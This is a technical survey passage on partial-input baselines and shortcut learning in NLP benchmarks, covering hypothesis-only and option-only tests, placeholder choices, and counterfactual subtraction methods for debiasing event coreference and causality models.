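Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found above-chance scores on six video benchmarks when the model saw no video. To see where the answer options help, they also had an AI agent search a video for evidence and showed it the options only when it had to choose. On the EgoSchema benchmark, the agent scored 80.8%, compared with 81.0% when it had the options from the start. When it had to answer in its own words, and another model matched the answer to an option, it scored 72.8%. The options evidently helped it choose an answer but made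 little difference to its search. But on another benchmark, LVBench, withholding the options during the search lowered the same agent's score by about three points.

Answering from the options alone may not always be a fault. One of Ovcharov's wrong options would let a child under 14 perform "various everyday transactions", but the wording in the Ukrainian civil code is "minor", not "various". A model that rejects the option for this reason is using knowledge of the law, even without the question.

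Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined this by reading the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They gave 12 language models only the options, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This happened to be right, but the model failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. In other cases, a model guessed the question and answered that. The guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as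 soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a later toolkit, separates the two cases by counting a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options but guess the question wrongly. GPT-5's judgements of whether the guess was wrong agreed with human annotators' 82% of the time. Similarly, an argument-only classifier that fills in "attempted ___" has recovered the missing part of the input, so its score does not show that the arguments are enough without a trigger.

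### When each part alone scores at the baseline

In a hypothetical event coreference dataset, the triggers of two mentions either match or differ, as do their arguments, and all four combinations are equally common. Two mentions corefer exactly when both triggers and arguments match, so one pair in four is coreferent, and always predicting "different events" scores 75%. A classifier given only the triggers can do no better, because half the pairs with matching triggers are coreferent and either prediction is right half the time. The same limit applies to a classifier given only the arguments, while one given the whole input can score 100%.

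A good dataset might look like this, since the task does need both parts. Even here, a matching trigger raises the probability of coreference from 25% to 50%. Accuracy does not show this increase because the probability never rises above one half, so the classifier's probabilities are worth examining as well.

A worthless dataset can produce the same pattern. Feng and colleagues built one from SNLI by putting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two code words together determine the label:

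| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A classifier that can read both code words can label every example correctly without using the meaning of either sentence.

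Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, so it solved about 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of these, it correctly answered "contradiction" when given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", apparently because people in the training data smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact, although a person might make the same guess.

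Niven and Kao's balanced data have a similar weakness. The warrants alone don't help predict the label there, but scores rose above chance when the researchers trained as well as tested on balanced examples. They attributed this to combinations of words in the claims and warrants.

The trigger shortcut depends on comparing two texts. A classifier given only one mention can detect "defeated" but not whether the other report uses the same word, so a direct copy of the hypothesis-only test would miss the shortcut. A hypothesis-only classifier would also miss the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues studied, because it has no premise to compare with the hypothesis. Trigger-only inputs avoid this problem by keeping the triggers of both mentions.

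### When one part alone scores well

A hypothesis-only score of 69% shows that a model could get many SNLI examples right without the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise. They used RoBERTa, which scored 70% on hypotheses alone and 91% on full examples.

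They selected SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. Then they rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails it. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving its old answer and get most of these examples wrong.

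The full-input RoBERTa classified about 73% of the 300 edited examples correctly, on average. It did best on contradictions edited into entailments (90%) and worst on neutral examples edited into entailments (42%). The simple word-based model scored 16%. RoBERTa scored about 75% on another 300 examples from a related task, which asks whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

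The model clearly used the premise, but the title's "they don't" is a little too strong. RoBERTa scored well below its usual 91% on these examples and got more than half of the neutral-to-entailment cases wrong. Wording typical of neutral hypotheses may still have influenced it. Some of the premises, which the researchers edited by hand, may also have been harder.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a case where the answer depended on how the model had learned the task. The task was to find the step where an AI agent went wrong in a 30-step log of its actions. The benchmark's creators had inserted the errors themselves, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs. A rule that ignores what the text says and picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

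Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error, so that the logs no longer stopped at the faulty step. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the benchmark, scored 58.8% on the original logs and lost about 4 points after the change. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Two Qwen models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% on the original logs. After the change, the smaller one lost 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger one lost 31 or 36. Before that training, the same change lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points, so most of its reliance on the cue came from the benchmark's examples. A pairwise scorer trained on ECB+ also learns from examples in which the shortcut usually works, so it may be more like the trained Qwen models than like GPT-4.1.

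## Placeholder inputs that isolate the effect of the trigger words

Researchers can see how much an existing scorer relies on triggers by running it unchanged, once on the full pair and once with only the triggers visible, and comparing the scores. The placeholder that replaces the removed words can be a mask token (the symbol that marks a blank in BERT's training), an empty text, or a vector inserted at a later stage of the network.

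Researchers can also correct the full score by subtracting part of the trigger-only score, because a high trigger-only score suggests that the trigger words account for much of the full score.

### Total effect, direct effect and remainder

Let *S*(*t*, *c*) be the score of a pair with triggers *t* and context *c*, where *c* is every other word, including the arguments, and let ∅ be a placeholder. The calculation uses *S*(*t*, *c*) for the full input, *S*(*t*, ∅) for the triggers alone, and *S*(∅, ∅) for an input with placeholders in place of both.

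total effect = *S*(*t*, *c*) − *S*(∅, ∅)

direct effect of the triggers = *S*(*t*, ∅) − *S*(∅, ∅)

remainder = total effect − direct effect = *S*(*t*, *c*) − *S*(*t*, ∅)

These terms come from mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure directly and also indirectly, by helping patients sleep. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a model's input in *Counterfactual VQA*. The treatment is letting the model see the input, and the intermediate variable is what the model infers from the parts of the input together. The total indirect effect is what remains of the total effect after they subtract the direct effect.

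Suppose a scorer gives two pairs the invented scores below. The wrong pair describes different events with the same trigger, like the reports about Denmark and Spain. The right pair describes one event with different triggers, like "hacking" and "murder".

| | Wrong pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trigger-only score | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Score with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
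| Total effect | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Direct effect of the triggers | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Remainder | −0.25 | 0.10 |

The context lowers the wrong pair's score and raises the right pair's, but not by enough. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the scorer still links the wrong pair and rejects the right one.

### Subtracting the trigger-only score

The debiased score is the full score minus a weight *w* times the trigger-only score:

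debiased score = *S*(*t*, *c*) − *w* · *S*(*t*, ∅)

This gives 0.60 − 0.85*w* for the wrong pair and 0.45 − 0.35*w* for the right pair. Both scores are 0.345 when *w* is 0.30, and the right pair scores higher for any larger weight. With a weight of 0.5, the wrong pair scores 0.175 and the right pair 0.275.

Both scores are now below 0.5, so a clustering step with the old cut-off would link neither pair. Subtracting trigger-only probabilities, which are never negative, lowers the score of practically every pair, so the cut-off has to be lowered too. One way to set it is to treat "same event" and "different events" as two labels, subtract the weighted trigger-only probability from each label's score, and pick the label with the larger result. This picks "same event" when the debiased score is above (1 − *w*)/2. For a weight of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25, which falls between the two pairs' scores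 and classifies both correctly. Classifiers that pick the highest-scoring label make this adjustment automatically.

The same rule can be written in terms of the original score. A pair counts as coreferent when

*S*(*t*, *c*) > 0.5 + *w* · (*S*(*t*, ∅) − 0.5)

With a weight of 0.5, the wrong pair needs a full score above 0.675, compared with 0.425 for the right pair. The subtraction effectively gives each pair its own cut-off, which is higher when the trigger words alone produce a high match score.

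Subtracting the trigger-only score hardly ever changes the order of two pairs with the same triggers, because their trigger-only scores are almost the same. If both pairs have "defeated" as the trigger, and a scorer gives 0.60 to the Denmark and Spain reports and 0.55 to two reports that do describe the same match, no weight on the subtracted score will put the second pair ahead. Only a scorer that makes better use of the arguments could rank the second pair higher.

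The result also depends on the scale. Some researchers subtract logits, the unbounded scores that a network converts into probabilities. For a two-label scorer, the equivalent is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On that scale, the right pair overtakes the wrong one at a weight of about 0.26, and the cut-off stays at zero. The right pair's score rises because the log-odds of 0.35 are negative.

### From questions about images to relations between events

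Niu and colleagues studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. People can guess many of the answers from the question alone. On an early dataset, "tennis" was right for about 40% of the questions about sport. Their model had three branches, which scored every possible answer from the question, the image, and both together, and a formula combined the scores. To get the question-only prediction, they kept the question branch and replaced the output of the other two with one learned number, the same for every answer. They subtracted this prediction from the full one at full weight (*w* = 1), and trained the number so that the two predictions were about equally sharply peaked.

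Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, brought the subtraction to text classification in a method called CORSAIR. It needs no extra branches, because it runs an ordinary trained classifier on two altered versions of a text. In the first, mask tokens replace the words that a summarising tool picks as the main content, about 62% of the text. The remaining words are meant to be those that should not decide the label. The second version has no words, and its output reflects which labels the classifier favours in general. CORSAIR subtracts both outputs, each with its own weight. Qian and colleagues tried weights from −2 to 2 and kept the two that scored best on validation data (labelled examples set aside for such choices).

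*Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapted this to finding the relation between two named entities in a sentence. Its method, CoRE, subtracts the model's output for an input that keeps the names but masks the context, and also the output for an input with neither. The weights were searched over the same range in steps of 0.1. One test sentence mentions the company ShopperTrak and its estimate of foot traffic in the U.S. A leading model predicted that the company has its headquarters in the U.S., which the sentence does not state. The model made the same prediction from the two names alone, and after the subtraction it correctly predicted "no relation".

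*Extracting or Guessing?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the closest case to event coreference because its placeholder input keeps the trigger words. The task is to decide which of two events started first. In "I went to see the doctor. However, I was more seriously sick", an earlier model put the sickness first, presumably because people usually see a doctor after falling ill. Wang and colleagues ran the model once with only the triggers "see" and "sick" visible and once on an empty input. They then subtracted both outputs from the original prediction, using weights chosen on development (validation) data.

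Tian et al., in *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, used a similar subtraction for NLI and fact verification, and also changed the training. They report better results on tests built around known biases, with no loss on ordinary tests.

### Gains on ordinary and shifted tests

If subtraction removes a shortcut, it should help most on shifted tests, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The table compares scores without and with subtraction. The "without" scores for temporal relations come from the same system with only this step removed.

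| Task | Measure | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering (Niu and colleagues) | Accuracy | 63.1 → 60.9 | 38.5 → 55.1 |
| Text classification with RoBERTa, mean of 11 datasets (Qian and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 68.6 → 69.8 | None |
| Relation extraction with the LUKE model on TACRED (CoRE) | Macro-F1 | 58.8 → 61.7 | 51.9 → 69.3 |
| Temporal relations, triggers replaced by synonyms in the shifted test | Micro-F1 | 80.3 → 82.7 | 78.6 → 78.7 |

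Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, however rare it is, while micro-F1 gives every example equal weight.

The large gain in visual question answering came mostly from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 43% to 91%. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, it rose only from 43% to 46%. The common answers in the shifted test differ from those in the training data. If the usual answer to some type of question is "yes" in training and "no" in the test, penalising "yes" is enough to get most of these questions right, whether or not the model makes better use of the image. Part of the gain also came from training with the extra branches. In Niu and colleagues' own runs, the base model scored 37%, a model trained with the branches but tested without subtraction scored 48%, and subtraction added another seven points.

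CoRE's shifted test is not fully independent of the method. Wang and colleagues built it by keeping only the examples for which the prediction from the names alone was wrong. CoRE's subtraction uses that same prediction, so with a positive weight it always penalises a wrong answer most heavily on this test. With CoRE, LUKE scored higher on this test (69.3), which is meant to be harder, than on the full one (61.7). The gain of about three points on the ordinary test is better evidence, although part of it may come from CoRE's use of the two entities' types to rule out some relations.

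On temporal relations, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect from a trigger shortcut. To make the shifted test, Wang and colleagues replaced common triggers with rare synonyms and rare triggers with common ones. The subtraction added 2.4 points on the ordinary test but only 0.1 on this one, and only 0.1 on another shifted test in which the events are far apart in the text. The macro-F1 results are better for the method, with gains of 1.6 points on the ordinary test and 1.8 with the synonyms. Still, if the subtraction had mainly removed a harmful reliance on particular triggers, it should have helped much more when the triggers changed.

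Qian and colleagues used only ordinary tests. More than half of RoBERTa's average gain came from one dataset of economic news, where its score rose from 53.6 to 61.3, and the subtraction lowered the score on two of the eleven datasets. When they also applied the training objective to the debiased score, so that training and testing would match, the classifier did no better than one trained and tested in the ordinary way. This makes sense, because training pushes whatever score it is given towards the labels. If the shortcut predicts the labels, the network can learn to put back what the subtraction removes.

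### Choosing a placeholder

The studies filled the gaps in several ways, and each leaves something different for the model to work with.

| Placeholder | Where researchers used it | What the model still receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | Context in CoRE, content words in CORSAIR | The number of missing words and the position of the rest |
| Attention mask | Context in temporal relations | The remaining words, usually with their original positions |
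| Empty text | The "neither" input in temporal relations | No words |
| Average vector | The fully blank text in CORSAIR | The average of the training documents |
| Learned number | Image and combined branches in visual question answering | The question branch's scores |

An attention mask stops the transformer from using the removed words when it builds the vectors for the others.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on a set of film reviews, ten times each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Mask tokens and attention masks lowered accuracy the least, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa on SNLI. Replacing word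 vectors with zeros was up to 10 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on the reviews. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model and combining the predictions produces the most natural text, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Mask tokens probably do well because both models had seen many of them during pretraining.

A placeholder that causes only a small drop in accuracy may still not be neutral. Mask tokens preserve the length of the passage, so if coreferent mentions tend to come from shorter sentences, a "trigger-only" score could partly reflect length. Deleting the other words instead of masking them removes that cue but leaves an unusual two-word input.

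Niu and colleagues compared their learned placeholder with alternatives on the shifted test. Theirs, which favours no answer, scored 55.1%. A placeholder that followed the frequency of answers in the training data scored 38.1%, slightly below the base model's 38.5%. One with a separate value for each answer, learned without constraints, scored 27.5%. The gap between the best and worst placeholders was larger than the method's gain over the base model.

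Inserting a placeholder vector is awkward in an ordinary pairwise scorer. The classifier takes the summary vector *s* and the trigger vectors *a* and *b* as input, and the transformer has already mixed the context into all three. Replacing *s* with a constant would leave the opponents' names encoded in *a* and *b*. The context words therefore have to be removed before the transformer processes the text, unless the model has separate branches, as in the event models of Mu and Li and of Yao and colleagues.

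### Inputs unlike the training data

A passage of one trigger and twenty mask tokens is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Its score may reflect how the network handles unfamiliar input more than the effect of the trigger.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how serious this can be for image classifiers. When they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, a standard network classified it as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Across many images, blacking out even unimportant patches shifted the network's predictions towards a few such classes. They called this missingness bias. It largely went away when they used a vision transformer, which can leave the patches out altogether, and it also shrank when they blacked out patches during training.

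Language models can be affected too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, included Llama 3.1 8B in their tests, replacing words in medical exam questions with a dummy string. They measured the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each label on blanked and on full inputs:

missingness bias = KL(label frequencies on blanked inputs ‖ label frequencies on full inputs)

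KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. In a trigger-only test, a scorer without the arguments might reasonably output "different events" more often, since most pairs are not coreferent, but this measure would count that change as bias.

Hase and colleagues argue that a model's score on a placeholder input can depend on accidents of training, whereas readers expect the comparison to reflect what the model learned from the data. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then replaces the word with a mask token. No training example contained a mask token on its own, so the score depends largely on the network's starting weights and other accidents of training. Critics usually object instead that nobody can tell whether a score changed because information was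 missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this objection is slightly misplaced because, for one particular trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the change.

Their remedy is to add a blanked copy of every example during training, with the same label. This raised accuracy on blanked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between placeholders, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The training also changed which words seemed to matter. On SNLI, they searched for a small set of words that would preserve the model's confidence. The words they found gave an ordinary BERT model slightly more confidence than the full text, but in models trained with blanked copies, confidence fell by about 15 points. An ordinary scorer's trigger-only score might also be inflated.

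This remedy does not show how much the original scorer relied on triggers, though. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, 64% of the pairs with matching triggers were coreferent, so a scorer trained on trigger-only copies of those pairs will learn to give a matching pair about 0.64 when it sees only the triggers. That score is sensible, but it reflects how often matching pairs were coreferent in the data. The extra training may also have changed how the scorer treats full inputs.

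Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They fit a linear formula that predicts the model's label for the full input from its scores on a blanked input. This correction takes little compute. It reduced the bias consistently on medical images, text and tables, and often did better than retraining. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. But their correction is meant to make the blanked prediction agree with the full one, while a test of reliance needs to preserve real differences between the two. A correction fitted to trigger-only inputs could hide some of the context's influence.

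A less demanding precaution is to repeat the test with several placeholders and several training runs. If the direct effect of the triggers is large with mask tokens but small with an attention mask, neither estimate is very reliable.

### When the effects do not add up

Subtraction can't cleanly split an event coreference score between triggers and context, because neither contributes a fixed amount. In the hypothetical dataset where triggers and arguments each match half the time, a pair corefers only if both match. A scorer that gives the correct probability for every input, including blanked ones, would give a coreferent pair 1.00 on the full input, 0.50 with either the triggers or the arguments alone, and 0.25 with neither.

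The total effect is 0.75. The triggers alone account for 0.25, the arguments alone for another 0.25, and the last 0.25 arises only when both are present. The formula for the remainder gives 0.50 for the context because it includes all of this joint effect. Subtracting the score with neither from the argument-only score gives 0.25 instead. Both calculations are legitimate, but the first measures the effect of adding the context when the triggers are present, and the second measures it when they are absent.

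This choice can affect accuracy. Niu and colleagues point out that some earlier methods trained a question-only branch and dropped it at test time. This amounts to measuring the other part's effect with the question's direct effect blocked. When they applied the subtraction to one of these methods, accuracy on the shifted visual question answering test rose from 47.1% to 54.7%. They argue that dropping the branch discards useful information, such as that a question beginning "what color" needs a colour as its answer.

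Subtraction can also discard useful information, since a matching trigger is real evidence of coreference. Suppose two short reports of the same match both say "defeated", and the scorer gives the pair 0.65 on the full input and 0.85 on the triggers alone. With a weight of 0.5, this pair needs a full score above 0.675, so the correction rejects a correct link that the original scorer accepted. A larger weight would reject more such pairs. The best weight depends on how common these pairs are compared with pairs like Denmark and Spain, which can differ between one news event and a whole tournament.

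### Removing a shortcut or recalibrating the model

Researchers usually choose the weights by trying many values and keeping those that perform best on development data. If the development data resemble the training data, the shortcut works there too, so a weight that removes it won't necessarily score better. The range searched for CORSAIR and CoRE includes negative weights, which would strengthen the shortcut. The search can still find weights that correct the model's general preference for some labels over others.

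Part of the correction subtracts the model's output for a fully blank input. When the blank is fixed, this output is the same for every example, so subtracting it only makes some labels easier to predict and others harder. This can raise macro-F1 on a dataset with many rare labels without changing how the model processes any text. The results also depend a good deal on tuning the subtraction weights. For one of Qian and colleagues' classifiers, the average score was 45.3 without subtraction, 46.7 with tuned weights, and 44.0 with subtraction but no tuning.

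The strongest evidence that such gains can be mere recalibration comes from models that read images. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined contrastive decoding, which is supposed to stop a model from reporting objects that are not in a picture. One version computes scores *L* for the real image *v* and for a distorted copy *v′*, then uses

*L*(*v*) + α · (*L*(*v*) − *L*(*v′*))

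Dividing this by 1 + α gives *L*(*v*) minus α/(1 + α) times *L*(*v′*), without changing which answer scores highest. This is the same weighted subtraction, with the distorted image as the placeholder.

The test asks yes/no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image, and half of the right answers are "yes". On one set of photographs, the LLaVA-1.5 model answered "yes" too rarely, 39% of the time. Subtracting the scores for the distorted images raised this to 46% and improved accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time. Subtraction raised this to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The model had mostly answered "no" to the distorted images, so subtracting those scores favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed.

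Yin and colleagues then tried a crude rule that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the first set of photographs it reached 89.6%, better than the subtraction. They conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce false reports of objects at all. This may not hold for every method of this type, but the earlier studies of text did not include a comparison with such a crude rule.

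In CoRE, LUKE originally scored 58.8 on TACRED. Its score rose to 59.5 with only the blank-input term, which can only shift the labels in the same way for every sentence, and to 61.7 when the term for the entity names was added. Most of the gain therefore depended on which names were in the sentence, and a uniform shift could not have produced it. But the names term could still be a form of recalibration that gives each pair of names its own cut-off, as subtracting trigger-only scores does for each pair of events.

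The subtraction also distorts confidence. After subtracting, Wang and colleagues had to replace negative probabilities with small positive ones and then rescale the scores. The rescaling reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the ordinary test from 49.6 points to 3.4. Event coreference systems would need a similar step, because clustering depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

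Researchers still use the method. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts an estimate of the effect of length from models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution, and *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) applies the same definitions of direct and indirect effects to language models that also process images. For a pairwise scorer, a fair baseline for subtraction would leave the scores unchanged and tune a single cut-off on the same development data. If subtraction beats this baseline on pairs with matching triggers but different arguments, and loses fewer correct links elsewhere, the gain is hard to attribute to a general change in how readily the scorer links events.

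## Event models trained with trigger-only and argument-only branches

Subtracting a trigger-only score from a finished scorer's output has two problems: the scorer never trained on inputs with most of the words removed, and the subtraction can't teach it to make better use of the arguments. Two event models try to address both problems during training. Each has a main predictor that receives the full input, a branch that receives only the triggers, and a branch that receives everything else. A branch that predicts from the suspected shortcut alone is called a bias branch.

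### Deciding whether one event caused another

Mu and Li (2023), in *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Counterfactual Reasoning*, built a model of this kind for the related task of deciding whether one of two marked events in a sentence caused the other, as in "The earthquake generated a tsunami". One sentence in their data reports that a 6.1-magnitude earthquake hit the Indonesian province of Aceh, in a region that a tsunami had devastated in 2004. The words "earthquake" and "tsunami" usually form a causal pair in the training data, but this earthquake did not cause the 2004 tsunami.

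The main predictor resembles a pairwise scorer, except that both events are in the same sentence. BERT acts as the encoder, the part of the model that turns words into vectors. From its output, the model keeps a summary vector *s* and the two event vectors *a* and *b*, and combines them:

*h* = tanh(*W* [*s*, *a*, *b*])

*W* is a matrix of learned weights, and tanh maps every entry of the result to a value between −1 and 1. A final layer turns *h* into probabilities for "causal" and "not causal".

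The two branches share an encoder and the matrix *W*, but each has its own final layer. A learned vector *e*₀ replaces a missing event, and another, *c*₀, replaces missing context.

| Part of the model | Text given to the encoder | Vectors given to *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Main predictor | The whole sentence | *s*, *a*, *b* |
| Argument-only branch | The sentence with both events masked | *s′*, *e*₀, *e*₀ |
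| Trigger-only branch | The two events without the sentence | *c*₀, *a′*, *b′* |

The primes mark vectors that BERT computes from the reduced text, so *a′*, unlike *a*, contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Mu and Li want the learned vectors to represent a complete lack of information, so that the model would have to guess about the missing part, but nothing in the training objective enforces this.

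At test time, the model subtracts both branches' probabilities from the main predictor's and picks the label with the larger result:

score = *P*(full) − *α* · *P*(argument-only) − *β* · *P*(trigger-only)

Mu and Li used development data to choose the weights for their two datasets. They set *α* to 0.15 and *β* to 0.35 for EventStoryLine, and both to 0.25 for Causal-TimeBank.

### Why the branch losses stop at the encoder

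The model trains on the sum of three losses, each of which measures the error of one prediction:

loss = *L*(full) + *α* · *L*(argument-only) + *β* · *L*(trigger-only)

Training normally uses backpropagation, which works backwards from a loss and adjusts the weights in every layer that contributed to the prediction. For the two branch losses, Mu and Li stop backpropagation before it reaches the encoder, BERT. The branches still learn to predict from BERT's vectors, but only the main predictor's loss changes BERT itself.

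The pair "earthquake" and "tsunami" is usually causal in the training data. If the trigger-only loss reached the encoder, training would adjust BERT until its vectors for those two words made "causal" easy to predict without the sentence. The main predictor uses the same BERT, so the shortcut would become easier for it to find too. Lovering and colleagues' experiments suggest that models rely more on a shortcut when it is easier to extract than the intended feature, so a branch meant to measure the shortcut could make the main predictor rely on it more.

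Mu and Li give a slightly different reason. They want each branch to predict only from its own part of the input. An encoder trained on the branch losses could learn to infer the missing part, such as the events from the context, and the branch's score would no longer reflect one part alone.

The protection is incomplete because the branches share *W* with the main predictor, and the branch losses adjust *W*. The trigger-only loss improves the part of *W* that is applied to the event vectors, which the main predictor also uses. This change to *W* also affects BERT indirectly, because the main loss passes back through *W* to reach the encoder. A separate matrix for each branch would prevent this, but sharing *W* makes the branches process their input more like the main predictor does, which is useful if their scores are supposed to represent its bias.

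Because the branches are trained, the trigger-only branch's score is a sensible estimate of how well the triggers predict the label but a weaker measure of how much the main predictor relies on them. The branch would give "earthquake" and "tsunami" a high score even if the main predictor used the triggers very little. The same limitation applies to a scorer trained on blanked copies.

### Results on seen and unseen events

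The branches improved results on both datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted causal pairs that are right) with recall (the share of true causal pairs that the model finds).

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine, BERT alone | 45.8 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| EventStoryLine, with branches | 48.7 | 59.0 | 53.4 |
| Causal-TimeBank, BERT alone | 49.8 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Causal-TimeBank, with branches | 54.1 | 53.0 | 53.5 |

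Precision and recall both rose. Changing the cut-off alone would probably not achieve this, because a stricter cut-off usually raises precision but lowers recall. However, the numbers of examples are small. Only 318 of the 7,608 event pairs in Causal-TimeBank are causal, so the gain there is roughly nine more correct links and 18 fewer false ones. Mu and Li also saw gains of about three points when they gave the model facts about the events from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge.

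Both branches helped. On EventStoryLine, F1 fell from 53.4 to 52.2 without the trigger-only correction and to 52.0 without the argument-only one. The corresponding scores on Causal-TimeBank were 52.6 and 51.8. Mu and Li conclude that context words cause the more serious bias, but on both datasets the scores with one or the other correction removed differ by less than a point.

In a more revealing test, Mu and Li trained on a random third of the EventStoryLine documents and split the remaining examples by whether their events had appeared in training.

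| F1 on EventStoryLine | BERT alone | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Both events seen in training | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| One event unseen | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| Both events unseen | 40.6 | 44.4 |

This is the pattern to expect if the correction weakens the model's memory of particular events. That memory helps when the same events appear in both training and test data, which a random split makes likely because the collection has only 22 topics and documents on the same topic end up in both halves. It doesn't help with new events, where the correction improved results by almost four points. Which model is better depends on how often new events will occur in use.

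The subtraction itself may be responsible for only part of this. As in event coreference, the subtraction gives each example its own cut-off:

cut-off = 0.5 + *α* · (*P*(argument-only) − 0.5) + *β* · (*P*(trigger-only) − 0.5)

Both branch probabilities are for "causal". The two weights add up to 0.5 on each dataset, so the cut-off cannot exceed 0.75. Ordinary BERT gave the Aceh sentence a 97.9% probability of being causal, so subtraction with these weights could not reverse its classification. The model with branches classified the sentence correctly, so its main predictor must have learned something different from ordinary BERT. This could be due to the shared matrix or to ordinary variation between training runs. Testing the new model without the subtraction, as Niu and colleagues did for visual question answering, would show how much the training contributed.

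Mu and Li also cite as evidence a drop in a measure of unfairness, from 16.7 to 2.1 on the EventStoryLine test set. The measure averages how far each prediction is from an even split between the two labels, so a classifier that gave every example the right label with complete confidence would get the worst possible value. The drop shows that the subtraction made the predictions less extreme, which it would tend to do whether or not it removed any bias.

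### How ACCI scores a pair of events

Yao and colleagues brought the design to event coreference in 2025, in a system called ACCI (Argument-Centric Causal Intervention). Its main predictor is the pairwise scorer with the vectors *s*, *a*, *b* and *a* ⊙ *b*. For two football reports that both say "defeated", the system computes three scores:

1. The main predictor scores the full pair, giving *P*(full).
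2. The encoder processes both passages with the triggers masked. The model keeps the summary vector, puts a learned vector in place of each trigger, and computes *P*(argument-only).
3. The encoder processes the two triggers without their passages. A learned vector stands in for the context, and the model computes *S*(trigger-only).

The final score adds the argument-only score and subtracts the trigger-only one:

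score = *P*(full) + *α* · *P*(argument-only) − *β* · *S*(trigger-only)

A clustering step then groups the mentions into events.

ACCI trains on *L*(full) + *α* · *L*(argument-only), and the argument-only loss updates the encoder. This could help the scorer compare participants and dates, for which it has no equivalent of the product *a* ⊙ *b*. To reduce the loss with the triggers masked, the encoder has to put other useful information into the summary vector, such as the difference between Denmark and Spain. But it could also learn to guess the masked triggers from the surrounding words and match those.

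It is unclear how the trigger-only branch learns. Yao and colleagues write that its loss is not used in backpropagation, so that the branch estimates bias without influencing the rest of the model. If they mean that the loss does not update the encoder, as in Mu and Li's model, it can still train the branch's own final layer. If the loss updates nothing, that layer keeps its random starting weights, and its output is a poor measure of how well the triggers predict coreference. The branch might instead use the main predictor's final layer, in which case its score would be closer to a measure of reliance on the triggers. The equations include a separate final layer for the branch but do not show how it is trained.

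The equations for the shared matrix are also inconsistent. The matrix's stated size fits the three vectors from the argument-only branch, but the trigger-only branch supplies four because it includes the product *a′* ⊙ *b′*. One matrix cannot accept both, so the code must differ from the published description somewhere.

### What "Oracle" means in the headline result

Yao and colleagues report 88.4 CoNLL F1 on ECB+ and call it the best result to date. They obtained it with the "Oracle" version of Ahmed and colleagues' system, which uses information from the test answers.

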